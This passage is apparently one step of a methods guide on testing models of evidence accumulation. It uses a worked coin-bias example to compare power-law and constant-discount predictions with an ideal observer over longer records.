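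7. Fix the parameters and predict conditions that played no part in the fit, such as longer records, reversed evidence or another readout. For example, suppose the possible biases are 55% and 45%, and every record has 55% heads. A power law with α = 0.25 and a constant discount can both predict a probability of 0.58 for the heads-biased coin after 40 tosses. After 160 tosses, the power law predicts 0.71 and the constant discount 0.78, while the ideal observer is at 0.96. Researchers should write down such predictions before collecting the longer records.
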